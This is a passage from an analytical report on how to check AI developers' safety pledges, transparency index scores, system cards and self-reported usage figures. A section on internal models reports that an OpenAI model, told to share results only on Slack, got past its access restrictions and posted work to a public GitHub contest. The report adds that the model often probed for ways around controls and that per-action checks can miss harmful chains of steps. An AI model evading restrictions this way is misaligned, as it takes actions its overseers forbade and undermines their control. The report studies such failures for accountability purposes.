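Inflection, the exception in the first group, supports them. The other six early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on the safety of advanced AI, and averaged 74%. Inflection scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed later. Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft hired away most of its staff in March 2024, but its score doesn't suggest that signing early helped by itself. Forum membership directly earned a company up to two points, or about 7 percentage points, which explains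 only a small part of the 34-point gap between members and everyone else.

### How to read a zero or a one

Companies promised to publish only under commitment six, so a zero amounts to a broken promise only there. Of the study's roughly 224 zeros, 40 fall under that commitment. The rest, more than four-fifths of the total, may reflect only a lack of public disclosure.

The 40 zeros are more serious. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and 15 described inappropriate uses. Only seven discussed effects on society such as bias, five published safety evaluations of severe dangers, and five published results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Companies were most willing to publish information that also helps to sell a model. Still, some of these zeros may not be breaches, because an early signatory could argue that the July 2023 wording required no report on a model below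 the existing frontier.

Some zeros depend on a few words in a company's document. Anthropic got no point for limiting access to model weights because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to the weights. Other zeros went to companies that mostly do not develop models and had few weights to protect. But when Wang and colleagues scored the marking of images and sound, they gave full marks to companies whose models produce neither. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without those four questions, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

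A score of one may reflect something the company would have done anyway. OpenAI had published GPT-4's system card four months before it promised the White House that it would report on its models. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards simply because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. To find out what the commitments changed, researchers would need to compare these scores with scores from before July 2023 and with scores for developers that never signed. King and Lenox could make both kinds of comparison for chemical plants.

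A score of one does not guarantee that the work was any good. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined their bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that technically met the commitment but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, told Transformer that the commitment's wording was so vague that a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

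The same article reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded all issues with its models. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for its bounties. Either OpenAI had widened the programme by then or the assessors interpreted the promise differently. OpenAI also scored full marks for red-teaming, yet Transformer cites a Washington Post report that it rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. The red-teaming score does not measure how long the tests lasted.

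Companies' own accounts of their compliance can be even more generous. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met its promise to share information with other companies and governments. The researchers counted that material as public reporting, but required more than public documents for information sharing. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic's web page on its commitments is more useful because it lists each promise beside the action the company says it took. Outsiders can check each entry, though the page does not prove that Anthropic kept its promises.

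Anyone repeating the exercise could fix several of these problems by recording four results instead of two: evidence that the company kept the promise, evidence that it broke the promise, no evidence either way, and not applicable. They could also reclassify many of the existing scores this way, using the researchers' published justifications.

### The G7's questionnaire

A company's silence is easier to interpret when it has agreed to answer set questions, as companies do when they join the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct. The OECD's questionnaire covers how companies identify and manage risks, what they report publicly, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they mark AI-made content, and what they spend on safety research and wider social aims. The code has 11 commitments, but Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign it the way they signed some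 national pledges.

The OECD publishes the answers under each organisation's name, so a scorer has only one document to read per company, and anyone can see when a company gives an empty answer. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had to review hundreds of documents, some hard to find on companies' websites, and could still have missed one.

In 2025 the OECD reviewed the first 20 submissions and found that organisations described a wide range of methods for evaluating risks, including adversarial testing. The larger technology companies tended to describe more developed methods. Tools for marking AI-made content were at an early stage and mostly confined to the larger companies. The answers behind these findings are unverified and mostly free text, so good writing may make a company look safer than a competitor with better engineering. Because participation is voluntary, the framework provides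 no information about developers that don't take part.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for better commitments. A commitment should be precise, stating a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion. It should be targeted, so that each company's promises fit its business. And it should be publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months later on what the company did about each promise.

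The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is short enough to test in this way. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its clauses, each of which can be rewritten as a question.

| What each company promised | A question for a scorer | Is it precise? |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" on models' capabilities and alignment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Does the company monitor every frontier model in all three areas, during training and after release? | Partly. It names areas, but gives no measure of "robust" |
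| To ensure that its models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | Has any of its models done so since the company signed? | Mostly. One confirmed case would break the promise |
| To "empower" an internal team to check the controls and have problems fixed | Is there a named team, and can it delay a release? | No. The powers are undefined |
| To work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Who is it, and has it finished an assessment? | Partly. The hiring is a yes-or-no matter, but the standard is missing |
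| To have an independent board committee oversee the work and receive reports | Who sits on it, and has it met? | Mostly, though "independent" is undefined |
| To meet other signatories and establish standards | Have they agreed on any? | No. The Accord names no subject or date |

(Alignment is how far a model pursues the goals its developer intends.)

The promise about hacking is the strongest because it covers what models do, not just what procedures a company has. Break-ins like the ones by Claude models that Anthropic reported before signing would violate it. The promise about an internal team repeats the verb "empower" from the 2023 commitments, for which only Google and Inflection could show evidence.

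The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's control is a weekly review of its models' activity. An auditor could confirm that the review happens each week and pass the company, even though a model could break into another organisation's system in an hour. The minimum standards due in January may close this gap. The year-end deadline for the internal team and the auditor already makes two of the clauses more precise, and from New Year's Day anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

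The Accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, in which Adobe and Palantir made essentially the same promises as OpenAI. It addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it gives all six signatories the same duties even though they release models in different ways. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it. Meta and Nvidia have also released models whose weights anyone can download, and a developer cannot monitor copies that people run on their own machines. For such models, the clause on controls during deployment would need different wording, perhaps about tests before release.

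The Accord does worst on public verification. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes the Accord's measures as intended to give the public, companies and customers greater confidence in advanced AI. Yet the reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the quoted clauses requires a company to publish the auditor's name, the findings or even the fact that an assessment took place. A regulator would have to obtain that evidence before it could use consumer law against a broken promise. Each company could publish one page with the auditor's name, the date and scope of the assessment, and the number of problems still open. This would answer many of the questions in the table and give hardly any help to an attacker.

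### The Dumfries House Principles

Before testing the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 as a promise, one has to know whether any company made it, and news reports differ. According to the headline of Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), four companies agreed the principles with the King, but Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) states that no company has formally signed. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement lists no signatories, and the launch statement carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) does not mention signing. The best reading is that people from the companies helped write the Principles but no company signed them. According to Freedom Bunker, royal sources told the Press Association that this help and the companies' presence at the launch show voluntary support.

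The ten principles, in the order Infobae gives them, vary a good deal in how far anyone could test them:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress. This is a belief, and no company could break it.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense. A scorer could ask whether a company has ever delayed a model on safety grounds, but would not know when it should have.
3. AI must serve people and the environment. Companies could publish their energy and water use, though the principle sets no limit.
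4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked. A possible question is whether anyone outside a company's management can stop a release.
5. People must remain responsible when the stakes are highest. Decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty must stay with humans, and a ceremonial sign-off is not enough.
6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one. This only settles their scope.
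7. AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design. Each adjective would need several indicators of its own.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly. The principle names nobody who should pay and no measure of fairness.
9. AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work. Employers and governments influence this at least as much as developers do.
10. AI should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people. A scorer could count free courses, as Wang and colleagues did for a similar promise in 2023.

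The fifth comes closest to a usable test. A developer could forbid customers from automating such decisions, and a hospital or court could report how often its staff overrule the system. If they never do, the human decision may be a formality. But the test would apply mainly to hospitals and courts, and none were among the named contributors.

The Principles also call for red lines on biological weapons, AI that replicates itself, and attacks on critical systems. According to Freedom Bunker, these should require international agreement, so the next step is largely up to governments. Under another clause, developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but there is no rule for dividing it. If a bank deploys a model badly and its customers lose money, the bank and the developer could both accept the clause and still disagree about who should pay.

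The Principles therefore fail all three criteria, and they contain no reporting requirement. This would be a more serious criticism if their drafters had meant them as commitments, but the launch statement presents them as values and limits for judging choices and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They are a reasonable source of questions to ask a company, but it would be unfair to score a company on them as if it had broken a promise.

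### The case for flexible wording

The case for loosely worded pledges is stronger than these results might suggest. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president, described them as a foundation for work with governments around the world. Wang and colleagues accept part of this, writing that voluntary measures can let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, think about more than their legal risk, and follow one approach across several countries.

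In Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, praises the Dumfries House Principles for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. People can also agree on a general aim before anybody knows how to measure it, and a company may refuse to sign a detailed text that its lawyers consider risky. Precise rules also encourage companies to do the minimum. If a pledge requires a bug bounty of $10,000, companies will offer $10,000, whether or not that attracts anyone competent.

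These arguments support flexible methods better than they support vague goals. A pledge could let a developer choose its tests for biological risks but still require it to name the tests, publish a summary and explain any omission. Companies can also comply minimally with vague pledges, as the bug bounties showed. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the detail in appendices to keep the main text readable. In IT-Online, Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but added that engineers now have to put them into practice, with clear accountability at each stage of a system's life.

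The Accord acknowledges that its steps may one day become laws or regulations. If they do, legislators will need to know which controls worked, which auditors found problems and how much the work cost. The signatories could start collecting that information now, in a common format, while still deciding for themselves how to run their tests.

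## Checking what a company says it is building

A developer's promises about testing and safeguards apply to particular models, so anyone checking whether it has kept them needs to know which models it has, how it made them and who uses them. Companies have promised to disclose little of this information. The White House commitments of 2023, for example, did not require companies to report what data or computing power went into their models, so a company can withhold those facts without violating those commitments.

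*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked how much 13 developers had disclosed about their flagship models and recorded some of the companies' reasons for withholding information.

### What a full description would include

Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer trained a model on their work, and customers want to know whether it used their conversations. Researchers need information about training data to interpret test results, because a model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers. Developers have a financial reason to withhold this information while copyright owners are suing them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Google also told the researchers that attackers could use disclosures to "poison" the data, for example by planting harmful material on websites that a developer is known to collect.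 That risk is a good reason not to publish a full list of websites, but a much weaker reason to withhold the total amount of text or the share in each language.

Regulators need to know the computing power used in training because the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations. People who plan electricity grids or live near data centres have an interest in it too. Engineers often estimate the computing needed for pre-training with a rule of thumb:

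operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Doubling the amount of text would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. This estimate excludes post-training. For models that use only some of their weights at a time, engineers count only the weights in use.

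Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can work out the third. This helps explain why Google refuses to publish its computing figures. It argues that competitors and "bad actors" could combine them with other details to reconstruct its methods. A company could meet much of this objection by giving a range, or by stating only whether a model is above or below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported an exact figure of 6 × 10²³ in 2024, about a seventeenth of the threshold, but gave no such figure in 2025.

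The number of weights largely determines how much hardware a model needs to run. Customers can use this number to plan, and security specialists can use it to judge whether a thief could run a stolen copy. It also gives competitors a clue to the developer's costs. Developers that let people download the weights reveal the number anyway, but most others keep it secret. Only two of the 13 companies disclosed what their models had cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, estimated $7–8 million.

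Companies are much more open about intended uses. All 13 publish what customers may and may not do with their models, which also helps them defend themselves in court. They have a better case for keeping individual customers' names confidential. Only seven of the 13 listed the abilities they had deliberately trained into their models during post-training. A bank learns little from a rule against hacking if it cannot find out whether the developer trained the model to look for flaws in software.

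Companies also use models internally before release, or without ever releasing them. Outsiders need to know about these models because one that can operate other software may affect people outside the company. Developers can object that disclosure would reveal their progress to competitors, and that an unfinished model may change faster than anyone can document it. The Index scores a single released model per company, so a developer could get a high score without explaining how its staff use an unreleased one.

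### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the latest edition of the Index in December 2025, following editions in October 2023 and May 2024. It covers "foundation models", which are much the same as general-purpose models. Companies get one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they meet. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, including how people use the model and how the company enforces its rules.

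The researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025 and asked them to report on their flagship models. Seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that its team was too busy. Another thought this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

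Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 pairs by discussion. Agreement was 75.6% when Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments. The difference is probably partly because the two researchers wrote their own indicators and did not have to interpret a politician's text.

Each company then had a week to respond to its initial scores, and many negotiated more time. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise. One of the paper's lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, all the scores were final before then and a colleague reviewed his work.

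The table gives each company's total. AI21's 2024 score appears as a range because *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports only that the company's score has fallen by less than 10 points since then.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
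| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
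| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| **Average of all companies scored** | **37** | **58** | **40.7** | |

IBM's 95 is the highest score the Index has given. The company earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Evidently a company can publish this information, but IBM's Granite was cheap to build, and IBM had less to lose than a frontier developer by explaining how it built the model. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

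Five members of the Frontier Model Forum scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. That would fit the weak commercial pressure to disclose safety information that most customers do not pay for.

Total scores can mislead readers interested mainly in systemic risk. OpenAI and DeepSeek are only three points apart, but OpenAI earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% for the safeguards built into its model, while DeepSeek earned 20% for each. DeepSeek made up most of the difference by disclosing more about its model and the computing behind it. A reader worried about biological weapons would therefore learn more from OpenAI's documents, though DeepSeek's would be more useful for reproducing the training.

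### Has transparency really declined?

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (the paper's abstract gives 40). The researchers announced the result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The title is defensible, but the 17-point fall greatly overstates how much the same companies' disclosures changed.

About two-thirds of the fall in the average score came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The four companies new in 2025 averaged 21.5, while those that left after 2024 had averaged more than 60. Scores for the nine companies included in both years fell by only five or six points on average. Even that smaller fall was largely due to Meta, which went from 60 to 31, and Mistral, which went from 55 to 18. The average of the other seven rose by about two points because IBM and Writer improved their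 scores.

The indicators also changed. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers rewrote, split or merged older ones to produce the other 36. They deliberately made some indicators harder to satisfy. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources in each category, for example, and they can earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the information. The total scores don't show whether points became harder or easier to earn overall.

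The rise from 37 to 58 also needs careful interpretation. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but scored 14 developers instead of ten. The researchers had gathered the information for the first edition themselves, but for the second they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was a real gain for the public, though it came largely from asking companies directly.

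The researchers searched by hand in 2023 and probably missed some information. When they tried an AI agent in 2025, on average it found more relevant material than they had for 13 indicators per company and less for eight. They still had to check its findings, because some that looked relevant were not.

Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score was about 36 in 2023, 53 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. All six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but only Meta and OpenAI scored lower than in 2023. Those two fell from first and second of the six in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

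Individual disclosures provide better evidence of a decline than the averages do. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21, despite its high score, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had given both the type and number of chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours of use. These companies had answered the same questions before, so the new indicators cannot explain why they stopped.

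The fall in Meta's score is stronger evidence of reduced disclosure than the fall in Mistral's. Meta wrote its own report in both years, whereas Mistral wrote one in 2024 but chose not to submit one in 2025. Company-written reports averaged 54 in 2025, compared with 25 for those the researchers wrote, partly because companies can add previously unpublished facts. The researchers also assessed an open-weight Mistral model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Mistral did disclose less about its flagship, but the change in model type and the lack of a company-written report also contributed to its 37-point fall.

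That decision was part of a wider change. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% submitted reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

Disclosure improved in at least one area, the protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues had found that most of the 16 White House signatories published nothing on how they protected theirs. In 2025, eight of the Index's 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, some because the Index had asked. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for secrecy on other indicators. The two lists of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly, but they suggest that companies can describe their security in general terms without much danger.

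The researchers found that companies had become more willing to admit what they withhold. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence explanation, about competition and intellectual property, for 27. Google's explanations are more useful than Anthropic's because some are specific enough to dispute. For instance, Google objected that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects, a problem developers could solve together.

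The 2025 edition was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results and advised caution about comparing them with 2024's. The researchers expect European law, which now requires a public summary of training data, to raise later scores. Some evidence on training data is more recent than the 2025 edition. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable models with downloadable weights came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is at least feasible for a publicly funded project.

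### How to check a system card

Readers can learn a good deal about the quality of a system card without access to the model. They can compare the card's date with the model's release date, check whether the card describes the version on sale, and see whether it gives enough detail about the tests to repeat them.

The release date matters because people may rely on a model from its first day. Companies can make that day hard to identify by releasing a model in stages. Google, for example, describes a process that may begin with internal tests, then add trusted outsiders and then a small share of users. The sensible date to use when checking a model card is the day ordinary customers first get access, even if the company still labels the model experimental.

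Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 in 2025 after a significant delay, according to Stanford HAI. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing these documents. A late model card may still be thorough and useful to researchers, but it cannot help customers who have already decided to adopt the model, or warn outsiders before people start using the model.

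Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, though it did release a model card with details of the hardware and greenhouse gas emissions from training. The Llama 2 technical report had listed kinds of content that Meta wanted the model to avoid, such as help with terrorism or unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no similar list for Llama 4. They also gave xAI no points for disclosing Grok 3's risks or built-in safeguards.

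Twelve of the 13 companies tested their models' abilities before release and published the results at release, but only four did the same for risks: AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that results on abilities help to sell a model, while results on risks may help someone sue its developer.

Checking a model's version is difficult. All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but six had no published system for numbering and retiring versions. To save money, a developer may also serve customers a compressed copy of the model, with weights stored at lower precision. Results from the full model might not apply to that copy. A good model card would specify which one the developer tested and whether its safeguards were on.

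Even IBM's disclosures have this problem. The Index scored the company on Granite 3.3, but the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from its report are labelled Granite 3.0. They include scores of 0.87 for deception and 0.86 for violence on the ATTAQ test, where higher is better. IBM may have published Granite 3.3's results elsewhere, and the two versions may behave alike, but a reader needs evidence that they do before applying the older figures to the newer model.

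IBM does much better on method. It names the test and gives a figure for each type of harm, and anyone can download the model and try to reproduce the results. If a company says only that a model passed its safety tests, an outsider cannot tell how hard the tests were. A useful model card gives the questions or a fair sample of them, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would have counted as a failure. For tests about biological weapons, the company may have good reason to show the questions only to an evaluator, but it can usually publish the rest.

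The Index set a demanding standard for reproducible tests, requiring companies to publish both the code and the prompts (the instructions given to the model). Few companies met it:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests at release | 12 |
| Enough to repeat the ability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Enough to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
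| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough to repeat the safeguard tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Without the item in the last row, nobody outside the company can rule out that a model had already seen some of the questions, which weakens the first row.

It also helps to compare a card with the company's earlier ones. In its GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained that reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and that it could warn, suspend or ban users. The card for o3, a later model, had much less detail about enforcement, according to Wan and colleagues. OpenAI may have kept the same procedures, but readers can't tell from the newer card.

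The Index has no scores for models released in 2026, so it cannot show whether system cards have since become more timely or more detailed.

### Models that only the company uses

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* noted that the public could not use the model. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof, which OpenAI published with a shortened version of the model's reasoning.

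Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the same model had caused problems inside the company. A long-horizon model can work on a task for hours or days without supervision. This one was unusually persistent and often looked for ways around restrictions that would have stopped earlier models.

| What outsiders might ask | Announcement of 20 May | Post of 20 July |
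|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | It solved a famous problem in mathematics | It can work on its own for very long periods |
| Who used it? | Researchers testing it on Erdős problems | Staff, in "limited" use; no number given |
| When did internal use begin? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did safety tests find problems? | Not stated | Existing tests missed them, so OpenAI built new ones |
| Did anything go wrong? | Not stated | Yes, with examples but no dates |
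| What did the company do? | Not stated | It paused access, added safeguards and restored limited access |

In one incident, staff had told the model to share its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model also had the instructions for a public contest in training small language models efficiently, which required entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model got past restrictions on outside access and submitted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the work, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

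OpenAI reported no harm from this, and the contestants evidently found the method useful. But the model had affected work outside the company before any outsider could use it, so a system card published at release would have disclosed that effect too late.

OpenAI deserves some credit for describing specific failures that it could probably have kept private. It warned that tests intended for models that work for shorter periods may miss such failures, and that controls which check one action at a time can let through a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. Other developers can use that information when they test their own models.

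The evidence for the new safeguards is weaker. OpenAI replayed a "small set" of earlier tasks and reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions. It did not give the number of tasks or the share of actions caught, and OpenAI itself judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access, but outsiders cannot assess this without knowing how much staff used the model.

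OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had begun restoring access "several weeks ago", so it must have known about the problems for at least that long. The two posts also do not show whether it already knew about them when it announced the mathematical result in May. If it did, competition would be a weak reason for having left them out, since the company had just advertised the model's abilities to every competitor.

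OpenAI could have answered most of the remaining questions in a short notice without revealing how it built the model. The notice would have stated when staff began using the model, roughly how many had access, which outside systems it could reach and which tests it had passed beforehand. An outsider can date one of the incidents because GitHub records when each submission arrives. The other examples in the post left no such public record.

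## Checking what a company reports about its effects

Most of a model's effects on its users leave no public record. Only OpenAI can search ChatGPT's conversations for signs of suicidal intent, and only Google can measure how much electricity its servers use to answer a question. When a company publishes figures from such data, outsiders usually have nothing to compare them with.

Readers of a figure reported by a company can ask what the company counted, which users it included, who did the counting and whether anyone else can examine the data. The answers can considerably change what the figure means.

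### Use at work

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 to show how people use Claude for work. For the first edition, an automated system built on Claude matched millions of conversations to tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. About 37% matched tasks in computing and mathematics, fields that employ roughly 3% of American workers. Anthropic classed 57% of use as augmentation, in which a person works on the task with the model, and 43% as automation, in which the person hands the task to the model.

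Researchers had previously relied mostly on surveys, in which people forget or exaggerate. Only a developer can study the actual conversations. Anthropic lets outsiders download its totals for each task but not the conversations, because users expect privacy. Outsiders therefore have to trust that Claude sorted the conversations correctly, even though a student's homework can look like an accountant's work. The Index also doesn't track what people do with the answers, so it cannot show whether anyone earned more or lost a job.

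The first edition left out businesses that connect Claude to their own software. When Anthropic added them in September 2025, it classed 77% of their use as automation, compared with about half of use on its own app. Someone who read only the first edition would have thought that people mostly work alongside the model.

OpenAI's equivalent is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), by economists from the company and from Harvard. They classified more than a million conversations automatically, so that no person had to read users' messages. Work accounted for 47% of messages in June 2024 and 27% a year later. Total use grew so much over that year that the number of work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million a day to 716 million. The study covered only personal accounts, so part of the fall in work's share may come from employers moving their staff to business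 accounts.

Programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages, while Anthropic's figure for Claude was 37%. OpenAI and Anthropic define their categories differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Claude is popular with programmers, and neither company's users are representative of everyone who uses AI.

### Users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The percentages sound small, but readers can easily convert them into numbers of people, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

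| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can belong to more than one group, so the rows do not add up to a total.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change a lot as its methods improved. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. Suppose 800,000 users are planning suicide and the detector finds them all, but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. That adds about 400,000 people, so a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. A detector that misses people who hint at their plans would make the count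 too low. Independent clinicians could estimate both errors by reading a sample of conversations with names and other identifying details removed.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have produced these numbers. They are probably the most uncomfortable figures any developer has volunteered, and they gave regulators and doctors a first idea of the scale. But they count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a service this large would have many users in crisis even if it harmed nobody.

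To learn whether ChatGPT helps or harms these users, OpenAI would have to find out what happened to them afterwards. It could also introduce a change in the model's behaviour to some users a few weeks before others and compare the two groups. The October estimates include no data on later outcomes and no breakdown by age or country. OpenAI reported that its latest update had cut undesirable answers by 65% to 80%, but it defined "undesirable" itself, with advice from clinicians.

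### Energy per prompt

In August 2025, Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which reported that a median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about what a television uses in nine seconds. Outsiders' estimates had depended on guesses about which chips a company used and how busy they were. Google measured its own machines and included cooling, ordinary processors and idle computers kept in reserve. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours, so companies that count differently could publish very different figures for equally efficient systems.

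The median shows roughly how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but it is a poor guide to total consumption. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a much harder tenth prompt uses 24, the median is still 0.24 but the mean is 2.6. To estimate the total, a grid planner would have to multiply the mean by the number of prompts, and Google published neither. It also left out training, images and video. Google's carbon figure, 0.03 grams per prompt, is lower because it counts the clean power the company buys, which may not be the power its data centres draw when the prompt runs.

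Google reported that the energy used for a median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. Total consumption could still have risen if people sent more or longer prompts, and outsiders cannot tell without the totals.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to the company, Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Outsiders cannot observe this share, which matters for systemic risk because a developer whose models improve their successors may progress faster than governments, customers or its own safety staff can adapt.

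What a company chooses to count also matters. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude had produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May. Writing code is only part of research, and a person may have decided what each piece of code should do, so the two figures can both be right.

The share of tasks that Claude leads can also rise without people doing any less. If staff carry out 99 tasks and Claude leads one, its share is 1%. If staff still carry out those 99 but Claude also leads 34 extra tasks that they would never have had time for, its share is 26%. The share also doesn't measure whether research has become faster, or how often supervisors threw Claude's work away.

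Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The models can process far more internal work than a panel of people could, and using them means the company doesn't have to show its secrets to anyone. But Claude is rating Claude, and if a newer version gives higher ratings to the same work, the figure could rise even if nothing else has changed. Anthropic could have several versions rate the same month's work and publish the differences. It could also let an outside researcher, bound by confidentiality, rate a random sample without seeing Claude's scores.

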